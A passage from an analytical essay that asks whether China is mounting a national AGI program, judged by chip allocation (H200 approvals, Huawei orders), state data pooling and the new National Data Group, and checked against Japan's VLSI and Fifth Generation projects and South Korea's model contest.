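The NDRC's approval of H200 purchases gives the state much more direct power over labs, because the same office can approve one lab's purchase and refuse another's. In July 2026, The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials also told them to use Chinese chips as far as possible for inference (running finished models). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

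ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, and by November several large internet companies had received about that many. Running at 40 percent of capacity, 10,000 H200s would complete the training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations from earlier sections in about 18 days. The NDRC was therefore approving enough chips for several competitors to each train a good model. On this evidence, its approvals fail the exclusivity test.

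No public report describes officials taking chips from one lab and giving them to another. DeepSeek's order from Huawei most resembles special treatment. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) reports that the lab is ordering 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, worth an estimated $2.56 billion, for a new data center in Inner Mongolia. That is about half of the 320,000 or so chips of that type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

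DeepSeek can afford the 160,000 Huawei chips without special help, since the price is about a third of what it raised in June. Its data center won't begin operating until late 2027 at the earliest, so Huawei could spread the deliveries over many months. But if Huawei delivered them all within a few months while Alibaba and ByteDance waited for chips they had ordered earlier, that would be good evidence of diversion, especially if DeepSeek had not paid extra for faster delivery.

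### What separates the explanations

A chip shortage and an AGI program both lead to rationing, but they should send the chips to different places. Explaining China's record also requires a third possibility, that China wants to build a chip industry Washington can't cut off. The table lists what an observer would expect to see under each explanation.

| | Shortage alone | Building a chip industry | AGI program | Record to December 2026 |
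|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets scarce chips | Many users | Many users, with orders steered to Chinese chipmakers | One training effort | Several large companies; Huawei has priority at SMIC |
| Nvidia chips on offer | Officials let them in | Officials limit them | Officials let them in for the effort | About 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong |
| After supply recovers | Rationing ends | Preference for Chinese chips continues | Priority for one effort continues | Supply has not recovered |

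The last row is the hardest to interpret. Rationing that continues after a shortage ends could come from a national program or from a government protecting its chipmakers, so an observer has to check who benefits. Rules that still favor Huawei over Nvidia when chips are plentiful would be industrial policy. If one lab still had first claim on every new cluster, that would be much harder to explain without a program.

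### When the controls loosened

Washington's decision to let H20 sales resume in July 2025 was a partial test of whether export controls explain Beijing's allocation of chips. If Beijing had been concerned only about shortage, it would have encouraged its companies to buy. Instead it discouraged them, and four months later it banned foreign chips from state-funded data centers.

McGuire argues that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. This seemed plausible in December 2025, when the United States approved the H200, but Beijing then held back the H200 as well. It could have been holding out for even better chips, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, though leaving companies short of chips for more than a year is a large sacrifice to make for a bargaining tactic.

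The H200 is the better test because the numbers are so large. Beijing relaxed somewhat in the summer of 2026. Nvidia's licensed sales to China rose from less than $0.9 billion in the quarter that ended in July to $2.4 billion in the next one. As the shortage explanation predicts, several companies got chips. But two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100 and has better memory, so the stockpile can be compared with Huawei's output for the whole of 2026:

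600,000 ÷ 880,000 ≈ 68 percent

Beijing was thus leaving unused an amount of computing power equal to about two-thirds of what Huawei would produce all year, while mainland companies paid triple the earlier price for H200 servers. According to Tom's Hardware, officials had also steered buyers toward installing most of their H200s in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent meanwhile ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia card that is legal to export, worth over $35 billion at list price.

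A state that put AGI first would probably have brought in at least some of the 600,000 chips and given them to its chosen lab. But it might have refused them if it feared depending on a supplier that Washington controls, and Nvidia's halt in November showed that this fear was reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that such a stockpile would build up in 20 percent of worlds with a program and 50 percent of worlds without one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4, and an observer who started with a 5 percent probability of a program would lower it to about 2 percent.

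Huawei's output of Ascend chips has also grown, nearly doubling in 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate, but so has demand, and chips are still scarce. Nobody has yet observed how Beijing behaves when its labs have enough chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia until at least 2030, so the full test may be years away.

### When both motives are at work

Beijing may be short of chips and want AGI at the same time. A shortage could even make a program more likely, because a country with few chips may feel it has to choose among labs instead of letting many try. A shortage therefore doesn't rule out a program, but it makes rationing by itself weak evidence of one. The same goes for more efficient use of existing chips, which Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina, sees as the purpose of the national computing network.

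The July guidance on H200s could serve both motives. Reserving the best imported chips for training makes sense in any shortage, because Chinese chips can handle inference more easily than training. A government would also do this if it cared most about the next frontier model. To tell these motives apart, an observer would need to know how the NDRC divides its approvals among the labs.

The Herfindahl index from the section on mergers can measure how evenly the chips are divided. If the NDRC divided 200,000 chips equally among the ten licensed buyers, each would get 20,000 and the index would be 1,000. If it gave one company 150,000 and divided the rest equally among the other nine, the index would be about 5,700. The known deliveries, of roughly 10,000 each, are much closer to the equal division. But they are a small part of the possible total, and the NDRC doesn't publish its approvals,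 so a larger delivery to one lab could have gone unreported. An observer should also compare approvals with requests, because a company that asked for five times as many chips as its rivals might get more of them without any favoritism.

Over the next few months, it will be easier to mistake the effects of export controls for signs of a national AGI program. Chinese labs that lose their rented computing abroad by February 17 will have to find it at home, and several may move into the same few large clusters within weeks of each other. Officials may help them by releasing some of the H200s in Hong Kong. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP story, cites experts who think the curbs give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chip development, so orders favoring Huawei may also increase.

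Several leading labs moving into one state-backed cluster would normally be strong evidence of a program, but in early 2027 it would be much weaker evidence, because the American rule could cause the same move in a country with no program. If Moonshot and Zhipu both moved into Zhengzhou that winter, an observer would need to find out whether each had its own contract and share of the chips, and whether they were still training separate models by the summer.

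## Judging the pooling of training data

China is short of chips but not of data, and the state holds records that no company can collect itself. A government building AGI would probably want to use those records. Since 2020, Beijing and local governments have set up a data regulator, dozens of data exchanges and a new central enterprise to move data between organizations. Together, these could look like a way to stockpile data for a single lab.

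### What a lab needs and what the state holds

A language model first learns from trillions of words of text and computer code, much of which any lab can collect from the internet. It then needs smaller, more expensive datasets, such as answers written by experts and problems whose solutions software can check. Models for robots need recordings of physical work. *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026) (in Chinese), a list of datasets in demand published by Beijing's economy bureau (北京市经济和信息化局), opens with first-person video of hands handling objects. It also includes design files and records from robot grippers, including the force they apply.

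*Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) explains that Chinese technical standards sort training data into three tiers. The lowest is general knowledge from encyclopedias and websites, and the middle is professional knowledge from papers and industry reports. The top tier, which the standards rate as highly sensitive, comes from organizations' internal systems. The state has an advantage in this tier. Public hospitals have records of which treatments worked, courts have case files, and the weather service and state laboratories have long series of measurements. Tax offices and the police have records on most of the population.

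Companies also hold a great deal of data. Xinhua reported that they produced about 90 percent of China's new data in 2025, though that presumably includes state companies. Manufacturers hold most of the records from factory machines. Government files would help a model with medicine, law or city planning, but probably less with programming and mathematics, where the state has no special stock of data.

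### From production factor to dataset plan

In 2020, Beijing classed data as a production factor, treating it as something that organizations could value and trade. Ownership was hard to settle, because a hospital, its patients and its software supplier might all have a claim to the same file. A December 2022 policy avoided that question by separating the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it, according to Yicai Global's *China Forms Data Resource Development Firm in Xiong’an New Area* (2026).

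The National Data Administration has worked out the detailed rules since 2023. Its *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* (2024), issued with 16 other bodies, aimed to double data trading by the end of 2026 and expand the data industry by more than 20 percent a year. Most of the plan concerns farms, ports, banks and factories. A passage on science calls for text collections to train large AI models, without specifying their size or who could use them. The data industry grew 15.7 percent in 2025, below the plan's target, according to GDN Online (2026).

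AI became more prominent in 2026. *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network* (Cheng, 2026) reports that in May the National Data Administration published a work plan with six initiatives on high-quality datasets for training advanced models and solving practical industrial problems. A full plan followed in June, covering 19 sectors and five newer fields such as robots and self-driving cars. Its target is for key sectors to have datasets that have proved useful in real applications by the end of 2028 (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions*, 2026).

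Hoffman argues that the June plan also serves social control, and the plan's text supports her. Its sectors include public security and social credit (the system that records whether people and companies obey laws and pay debts), and its standards for a good dataset include a "correct" viewpoint. Social control is a third possible reason for Beijing to pool data, besides industrial policy and AGI, so the pooling is weaker evidence of an AGI program.

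The timetable is also slow for a state trying to move quickly. Under the National Development and Reform Commission's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), pilots run until 2026, large-scale construction starts in 2027, and the main structure should be ready by 2029. The guidelines don't specify which ministries will enforce them.

### How an exchange sells a dataset

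The data exchanges are state-supervised marketplaces. A seller registers and submits a sample of the dataset, with proof of where the data came from and that it was collected legally. The exchange checks the source, the quality and any permissions for personal information, then issues a certificate for the dataset. It keeps records of the whole transaction, for at least 20 years in Hubei province. *数据交易所的双重属性及规则建构* (侯 and 施, 2026, in Chinese) describes these steps and notes that the checks vary. Shanghai's exchange reviews only the form of the application and leaves checks of the substance to other firms.

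Buyers and sellers generally negotiate the price of data. Under a 2025 rule, products made from public data are free for public administration and public welfare, while industrial users may have to pay a government-guided price, according to Beijing Daily's *成立国家数据集团有何深意* (2026) (in Chinese). The April draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) also suggests subscriptions and token-based prices.

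The seller can deliver a copy of the data or let the buyer's software request it through an API. With privacy-preserving computing, the buyer gets only the results of a calculation, not the underlying records.

Few organizations have used the exchanges. Zhang Lifeng and Tian Xiaochun (2026) of the State Information Center, a government research institute, compiled these estimates in *数据要素价值实现的平台范式、潜在风险与治理规制* (in Chinese).

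| Exchange | Opened | Total turnover to the end of 2025 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Guiyang | 2015 | Under 2 billion |
| Shanghai | 2021 | About 2 billion |
| Beijing | 2021 | About 1.5 billion |
| Shenzhen | 2022 | About 1.5 billion |
| Zhejiang | 2016 | About 1 billion |
| More than 40 smaller exchanges | 2015–2023 | Mostly under 100 million each |

Rough estimates put the total turnover of all the exchanges at 10 to 20 billion yuan over a decade. DeepSeek raised at least five times as much in October 2026 alone. The estimate for Shanghai may be too low, because Stokols (2026), in *China’s National Data Group 国家数据集团*, gives 1.16 billion yuan for 2023 alone. Official turnover figures can also be too high, since Fu and Zheng (2025), in *Why Have “On-Exchange” Data Trading Institutions Performed Poorly?*, found that some exchanges inflate their numbers to look busy.

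Data is hard to sell in this way. A buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, and after that may no longer need to pay for it. A seller can't easily stop the buyer from copying or reselling it. Zhang and Tian contrast this with satellite images, which sell well outside the exchanges because they have one clear owner and a buyer can judge them by their resolution. Stokols adds that private companies fear attracting regulators or giving away trade secrets. An executive in Shanghai told him that two companies can sign a contract with each other instead.

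In February 2026 the National Data Administration and three other bodies announced that they would strictly limit the number of data exchanges and reorganize them where appropriate. If several exchanges merge in 2027, the obvious explanation will be that China had more than 50 of them, with very little trade on them.

### China National Data Group

On October 20, 2026, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang unveiled the plaque of China National Data Group, the hundredth central enterprise, in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Xinhua describes the company as a national team for data services, a leader in connecting data infrastructure and a "strategic force" for innovation in data technology. It is supposed to help industries organize their data and to supply datasets and text collections to AI developers. China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) reports that Ding called its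 creation a major strategic decision by the Party's Central Committee. Such backing shows that the leadership cares about data but not that it wants AGI, since China's aircraft-engine company had similar support.

SASAC acts as owner, but the company has seven shareholders, all state bodies. 钛媒体's *国家数据集团有限公司已完成工商登记，注册资本300亿元* (2026) (in Chinese) lists their stakes from registration records: 20 percent for SASAC, 15 percent for each of the three telecom carriers, 12.5 percent for each of the two national grid companies and 10 percent for Xiong'an's development company. Together they have committed 30 billion yuan, though they may not have paid it all yet.

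The 30 billion yuan is about 15 percent of what ByteDance plans to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. It is only three times the registered capital of Fujian province's data company, which is 10 billion yuan according to *新央企国家数据集团成立，它将干这些事* (祝, 2026, in Chinese). Still, it would cover DeepSeek's whole order of Huawei chips, so the budget doesn't rule out training a large model. The company's registered business includes AI application software and a public data platform for AI.

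The new group's chairman, Jian Qin, ran the telecom company China Unicom. Its general manager, Chen Ronghui, was deputy head of the National Data Administration and before that ran Fujian's data company. Stokols sees the group as an attempt to consolidate ineffective local exchanges and provincial data companies. That fits the evidence well, since 陈 counts more than 100 local data groups, and a buyer who needs hospital records from five provinces may have to negotiate with each one.

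央广网's *国家数据集团在雄安揭牌成立* (2026) (in Chinese) reports that the National Data Group does not intend to replace the market. But the official accounts of the launch omit the terms that would show whether it favors anyone: which records ministries and hospitals must provide, what AI developers will pay, and whether the group may refuse a buyer or serve one lab first.

### State collections for training models

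The National Data Administration counts what it calls high-quality datasets, meaning collections ready for training AI models. Hoffman cites an official figure of more than 35,000 in June 2025, totaling over 400 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). By August 2026 there were more than 126,000, totaling over 1,815 petabytes.

These totals say little about language models. The example used in earlier sections, a training run on 20 trillion tokens, needs far less storage. At about four bytes per token:

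20 × 10¹² tokens × 4 bytes = 80 × 10¹² bytes, or 0.08 petabytes

1,815 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 23,000

The official total is thus about 23,000 times the size of the text for that run. Most of it must be images, video and measurements rather than text.

A dataset in the official count may also be unavailable to outsiders. A national platform for finding datasets opened on a trial basis in April 2026. It had published just over 1,700 datasets by August, according to 金融界's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026) (in Chinese), a machine-written item that may contain errors. That would be little more than 1 percent of the official count. Officials describe the system as "physically distributed but logically centralized", meaning the catalog is central but the data stays with the organizations that hold it. Like the monitoring of data centers, the catalog shows officials more of what exists without putting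 it all in one place.

State-backed institutes have released text collections that outside developers can download. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published WanJuan in 2023, with more than a terabyte of text, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released about half a terabyte of filtered Chinese web text in 2024. A terabyte is roughly 250 billion tokens, or just over 1 percent of the text in the example run. Such collections help universities and small companies more than a frontier lab, which gathers far more text itself. China Telecom's AI arm has over 20 trillion tokens, enough for a frontier run, but it built that collection for its own models, as its private rivals do.

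The 2026 dataset plan does not favor any one developer. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, classes it as state aid open to all firms. The April draft also encourages public-interest institutions to release basic datasets as public goods.

### Why pooled data is weaker evidence than pooled chips

Several labs can use the same data at once. 祝 gives the example of a city's traffic records, which can help a navigation app predict congestion, a carmaker train self-driving software and a retailer choose a site. A chip training DeepSeek's model can't train Alibaba's at the same time, but if the state gives DeepSeek a copy of some hospital records, Alibaba loses nothing and can receive its own copy the next day. The 80 terabytes in the example would take less than two hours to send over a 100-gigabit link.

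A state can therefore pool data without meeting the diversion test. Preparing data can meet the test, because a doctor who spends a month checking medical answers for one lab can't spend that month working for another. China has seven pilot cities for labeling data, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). If officials reserved the best experts there for one developer, that would be diversion.

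The data policy doesn't pass the other tests either. Supplying a dataset doesn't give the state power over what a lab trains. The standard on "correct" viewpoints doesn't either, for the same reason the chatbot rules don't. Rival labs can keep working, and sharing the cost of cleaning data may make that easier. The aim is mixed. Better data could improve a general model, but the June plan covers sectors from farming to tourism.

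Suppose, for illustration, that a national data company would appear in 60 percent of worlds with an AGI program and 50 percent of worlds without one. An observer who gave such a program a 5 percent chance would raise that to about 6 percent on seeing the company. The dataset plan and any merger of exchanges should add little, because they belong to the same policy.

### Reserved data and forced transfers

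Data reserved for one developer would be much better evidence. For example, officials might give one lab hospital records from the whole country and refuse the same records to its rivals. Privacy could explain a short list of approved users, but it would be a poor reason to turn away every other lab that met the same security rules.

An order for private labs to hand over their own training data would be even stronger evidence of a program. A lab's filtered text, expert answers and training problems are among its main advantages over competitors, and a government that only wanted to organize public records would have no reason to take them. If such an order had a 30 percent chance of occurring with a program and a 2 percent chance without one, seeing it would raise the observer's estimate of the probability of a program from 5 percent to about 44 percent.

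Neither step appears in the 2024 or 2026 plans or in the official accounts of the data group's launch. The state does have some legal power to demand data. Hoffman points out that the 2021 Data Security Law requires data exchanges to give data to police and state security agencies on demand. A similar demand to an AI lab could stay secret for a long time, because the lab would keep its own copy and could continue releasing models as before. An observer would be more likely to learn of the demand from the lab's employees than from a change in its products.

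## Testing the method on Japan's VLSI consortium and Fifth Generation project

Nobody knows yet how China's consolidation will turn out, so we can't use it to check whether the four tests give the right answers. Two older Japanese projects can help, because in both the government brought rival computer companies together for research and foreigners had to judge what that meant. The VLSI project, which ran from 1976 to 1980, was for research on chips. The Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, aimed to build computers that could reason, and some Americans saw it as a bid to dominate the world economy through AI.

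### Five rivals and one laboratory

VLSI, or very large scale integration, means putting a very large number of electronic components on one chip. In 1975 the Japanese expected IBM, then far ahead of them in computers, to bring out a new model with VLSI chips by 1980. According to *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983), leaders of Japan's ruling party pushed for a joint laboratory because they thought the country had too many computer makers to cope with IBM. The companies disliked the idea but wanted the subsidy. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part, under the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). The organizers left out a sixth company, Oki, which was in financial trouble.

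The project spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million) over four years. The government supplied 30 billion of that, or 43 percent, as interest-free loans that the companies had to repay. National Academies Press' *"Hybrid" Organizations* puts the government's share at 60 percent, but that figure may be the companies' share, reported by mistake. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray 1993) also says the government supplied 30 billion yen, out of a total of 72 billion.

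About 100 researchers, most on loan from the five companies, worked in a joint laboratory in a wing of NEC's research center. The companies had argued for half a year about where to put it. The laboratory worked on basic technology that all five needed, and three of its six teams worked on drawing finer circuits. Two other laboratories, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and one for NEC and Toshiba, developed the applications. In practice these were scattered among the companies' own sites and exchanged little information.

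Most of the work took place inside the companies. Ray, a British researcher who interviewed Japanese officials and company staff, cites an earlier study that found the joint laboratory's research topics made up only a minor part of the project's work. The patents also suggest limited cooperation. The project produced more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory, but only 16 percent of the total came from researchers from different companies working together.

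### What the VLSI project contributed

By 1980 the project had built three kinds of machine that used electron beams to draw lines a micrometer wide or less. Imports made up 70 to 80 percent of the Japanese market for chipmaking machines when the project began, and about 50 percent by 1980. Computer History Museum's *1978* credits the program and its commercial follow-up with Japan's lead in the 1980s in memory chips of 64 kilobits and above.

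Scholars disagree about how much of this the companies would have achieved alone. Daniel Okimoto, a political scientist whom Ray quotes, thought they would probably have made the same advances without the project, only later. He called speeding them up "a nontrivial but hardly revolutionary accomplishment". Sakakibara gives the project more credit, especially its joint laboratory, where rivals learned to talk to each other. He also notes that the project's yearly budget was two or three times what the five companies could otherwise have spent on chip research.

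That budget supports Okimoto's view that the project saved time, but it can't show how much. The budget was not large by American standards. Bell Laboratories was reportedly putting $117 million and 1,500 people into VLSI, and the head of Texas Instruments said his company could afford the Japanese sum on its own. Since most of the work stayed inside the companies, the project looks more like a subsidy to five competitors than a merger of their research. Ray reaches much the same conclusion and adds that the companies had an unusually clear target, because American firms had already shown which technology would sell.

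### The Fifth Generation project

MITI announced the Fifth Generation project at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The project bet on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. For example, given a list of parents and children and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out everyone's grandparents. The project also bet on parallel machines, in which many processors work on a problem at the same time. According to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), the plan called for a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second. MITI also hoped for computers that would understand speech and pictures, translate, and learn.

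The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo in April 1982 to do the research. Its leader, Kazuhiro Fuchi, wanted only researchers under 35 and borrowed most of them from companies for three years at a time. *Progress on the project* (Ahl, 1984) reports that ICOT had 42 researchers that April: 35 from eight companies, four from the telephone company NTT and three from MITI. By the end of 1990 there were about 100.

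The project received much less money than foreigners expected. In *The fifth generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) reported that the government planned to spend about $450 million over ten years and expected the companies to match or even double that. The companies never did. They sent researchers, and the government paid for them. The government itself spent about 54 billion yen over 11 years, which Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts to $417 million. That looks close to the plan only because the yen had risen so much. At the rate of 243 yen to the dollar that Sakakibara used in 1983:

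$450 million × 243 ≈ 109 billion yen

54 ÷ 109 ≈ 50 percent

In yen, the government spent about half the announced sum. If the companies had matched the original plan, the project would have had about four times the money it got.

ICOT built its own workstations, a parallel programming language called KL1, an operating system and five models of parallel computer. The largest had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, or about half the target. *Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Laws, August 1984) summarizes a New York Times report in which Fuchi said the project had already drastically cut back its goals for vision, speech and translation. He later told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that parallel processing, not understanding language, was now the main goal.

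By then other approaches looked more promising, including neural networks, the technology behind today's large AI models. Ray cites a *Nature* article arguing that MITI couldn't change course because it had promised the Ministry of Finance a machine with 1,000 processors. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) defends the original choice on the grounds that neural networks were "a good seven years away" when MITI made it. That is a fair defense of the 1982 decision, but it doesn't explain why ICOT was still building logic machines in 1992.

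### Why the companies held back

Ahl reported that many companies, including some that lent researchers, did not fully support the project at first and that many thought it too idealistic, but that attitudes had changed dramatically by 1984. But Michael Cusumano, a scholar of Japanese industry cited by Ray, found that only the company that had agreed to build the hardware showed any enthusiasm. The others may have been uneasy about sharing a laboratory, but he thought they held back more because the work was risky and had no immediate commercial use. They had mainframes and memory chips to sell in the meantime. Fuchi's age limit also kept their senior engineers from joining.

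A company could support ICOT in public and still keep its distance. NEC left its logo off the equipment it showed at the project's 1992 exhibition, reportedly to avoid association with the project. Most participants built a single prototype and never put it into production, according to Tech Monitor. According to a New York Times story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the government offered the software free in 1992 to anyone who wanted it, including foreigners.

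Despite the companies' reluctance, ICOT trained many young engineers, and its work on parallel programming earned respect abroad. But the verdicts from 1992 should be read with some caution. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) describes that year's evaluation workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" by logic programmers who wanted MITI to extend ICOT's life. Treleaven's favorable report dates from the same month.

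### The alarm abroad

The loudest warning came from *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. It argued that Japan would gain leverage over every other industry if it led in machines that process knowledge, and that America needed a large national project of its own. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's knowledge, and ICOT's plans drew on similar ideas.

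Feigenbaum had something to gain from the alarm over the Japanese project. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts that Feigenbaum praised the project as an invited speaker in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. AI research had lost much of its American military funding in the 1970s, and Garvey argues that Feigenbaum used the Japanese threat to win it back. He may still have been sincere, since a researcher who believed in expert systems would naturally fear a country that invested in them.

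Governments and companies responded quickly. The figures here come from Garvey and Ray.

| Response | Began | Funding | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), United States | 1982 | Paid for by member companies | Joint research center in Texas for 13 companies |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States | 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years | AI and parallel computing for the military, run by the research agency DARPA |
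| Alvey program, Britain | 1983 | £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public | About 200 joint projects by companies and universities |
| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | About $1.5 billion over five years | Cross-border research on chips, software and automation |

Garvey converts Alvey's budget to $500 million, so the three government programs came to about $3 billion, roughly seven times what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation. Some of that money would have gone to computing anyway, and companies contributed part of the British funding. Garvey also says the size of DARPA's program inspired ESPRIT. If he is right, Europe was reacting partly to the American response to Japan.

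### The more cautious readers

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, visited ICOT and learned that nobody there was working on common sense, his own specialty. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, McCarthy (1983) expected the parallel machines to succeed because building them was a straightforward engineering task. He doubted the project would reach its grander goals, because they needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. He also noted that a project with forty people was "a tiny part of the total Japanese computer effort".

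This was close to what happened. McCarthy was biased, because he had created LISP, the American programming language that ICOT rejected in favor of Prolog, and he preferred grants for individual researchers to national projects. But any visitor could easily check his best evidence, the number of staff and what they were working on.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck had seen much the same thing. When they visited in August 1982, they found forty researchers at long tables in one room, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. They wrote that most American graduate students would scorn the setup. They saw it as the modest start of a revolution, while McCarthy judged what the project could do by its size.

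Garvey reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, observed in a 1983 review that leading American AI researchers had claimed in 1958 to be close to the same goals as the Fifth Generation project. Japan's ambitious plan was therefore no better evidence of a coming breakthrough than those earlier claims had been.

### The four tests in 1982 and now

By 1982 an observer could see that the VLSI project was not a single national program. The government attached conditions to its loans, but the companies fought over the research topics and kept control of their own products. The project aimed to develop chips, and it borrowed about 100 researchers for four years, a small diversion of staff. The five companies kept selling competing chips, and NTT had its own VLSI project with three of them. Later studies mainly add that the companies did even less of the work jointly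 than the publicity suggested. Japan's trade ministry, METI, now calls the VLSI association a typical example of industrial promotion.

The Fifth Generation project is a harder case because it aimed at something like general AI.

| Test | What was public in 1982 | What is known now |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Passes for ICOT, since MITI set the plan and paid for it | Same for ICOT, but the companies still chose their own products |
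| Diversion | Unclear: only 40 researchers, but companies were expected to add a lot of money | Fails: about 100 researchers at the end of 1990, and no company money |
| Exclusivity | Fails: the eight companies were still rivals | Fails: most never put ICOT's machines into production |
| Aim | Passes: machines that learn, reason and understand speech | Passes on paper, but the project had cut back several goals by 1984 |

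On the 1982 evidence, ICOT was a government laboratory with a very ambitious goal in a country with many competing companies. The tests would have classed it as one more effort and ruled out a single national program. The main uncertainty was whether the companies would pay. Ahl reported in April 1984 that they had paid nothing, so an observer who kept checking would have known within two years.

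Observers of Japan could also count similar cases, which they cannot do for AGI programs. About forty research associations with MITI subsidies existed when the VLSI project began, so another one meant very little. The VLSI project's joint laboratory was more unusual, because none of the other associations had one. By the early 1980s, however, Japan was also using central laboratories for optoelectronics and supercomputer components. An observer who knew this would not have treated ICOT's laboratory as a sign of national mobilization.

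These results are encouraging but limited. Neither project was a single national program, so the two cases can't show how often the tests would miss a real one. Anyone who designs tests today also knows how both projects ended.

### Three errors of reading

MITI did not command Japan's computer industry, although many foreigners took the research consortium as evidence that it did and spoke of "Japan Incorporated". In 1971 MITI had tried to use subsidies to push the six computer makers into three groups, but even the supposed partners Hitachi and Fujitsu fought each other. The companies that lent researchers to the VLSI laboratory continued to judge their performance, and all the researchers went back afterward. In any joint laboratory, it is useful to check who decides the researchers' promotions, because people on loan have good reason to protect their employer's interests.

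Readers of the Fifth Generation plan made a different mistake when they treated its stated aims as a measure of capability. The watchboard Hannas and colleagues proposed in 2022 might well have led its users to the same mistake, since ICOT was a new institute with a growing budget, hand-picked researchers and all the right keywords. It would have been more useful to ask how many people ICOT had, what equipment they used, and which parts of the plan nobody was working on. McCarthy found out the last of these by asking a single question during a visit.

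The third error was to overlook the companies that kept competing. While Americans worried about thinking machines at ICOT, Japanese companies were taking the memory chip market with products from their own factories. Someone who watched only the national project would have missed this more immediate challenge to American industry.

### What the alarm got right

American chipmakers had good reason to worry about VLSI. By the mid-1980s Japanese competitors were pushing them out of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. DRAM makers also drove manufacturing improvements that other chips depended on. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* describes how the project became the subject of a major trade dispute over "targeting", or state support for a chosen industry. American companies complained that they had no access to the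 project's patents, and in January 1980 MITI agreed to license them.

The four tests would have given no warning of this, because they check whether a state is running a single program, and five subsidized rivals can take a market without one. In 1987 American chipmakers and the Defense Department set up their own consortium, Sematech, to improve chip manufacturing. The department provided $500 million over five years, and 14 companies contributed a similar amount. Sematech was a response to a measurable loss of market share, which made it much better founded than the fear of ICOT.

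Even the responses to ICOT were useful. Alvey brought British companies and universities together and trained more researchers. Treleaven recalls that companies and universities in Europe had previously had little contact, even within one country. The American companies behind MCC helped persuade Congress to relax the antitrust rules on joint research. The National Science Foundation also got more money for computing and went on to strengthen America's lead in computer networks.

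Alvey was disappointing, though, as a way to compete with Japan. Its official evaluation, which Ray worked on, found that British companies lost market share during the program and that several major ones came under full or partial foreign ownership. Ray thinks Western governments had copied the wrong thing. They paid rival companies to share early-stage research, hoping this would make them competitive. Japan's chipmakers had gained most from work close to the market, which they did largely in their own laboratories and did not share.

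## Applying the same tests to other countries today

Nobody can count past AGI programs the way observers of Japan could count research associations, but an observer can check whether a sign also appears in countries where few people suspect a crash program to build AGI. This helps estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sign if no program exists. If almost every country that wants an AI industry supplies chips to its developers, finding that China does so can't raise the odds of a Chinese program by much, however useful the chips would be to one.

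Many governments are also motivated by sovereignty, which has little to do with AGI. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) observes that national strategies increasingly cite domestic models and public computing as evidence of sovereignty. A government that fears losing access to foreign AI may want its own model even if that model is well behind the best.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea launched a contest in June 2025 to produce a homegrown model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the world's best, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. It supplied them with chips, helped pay for training data and planned to drop the weakest teams in stages until two remained. An observer who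 saw this in China would note that the government had picked official teams, pooled chips and forced the field to narrow.

In January 2026 the ministry eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud, whose parent runs the country's leading search engine. Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry judged that the model was not independent enough. The startup Motif Technologies then joined through an extra selection round. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* that the ministry dropped Motif as well in August.

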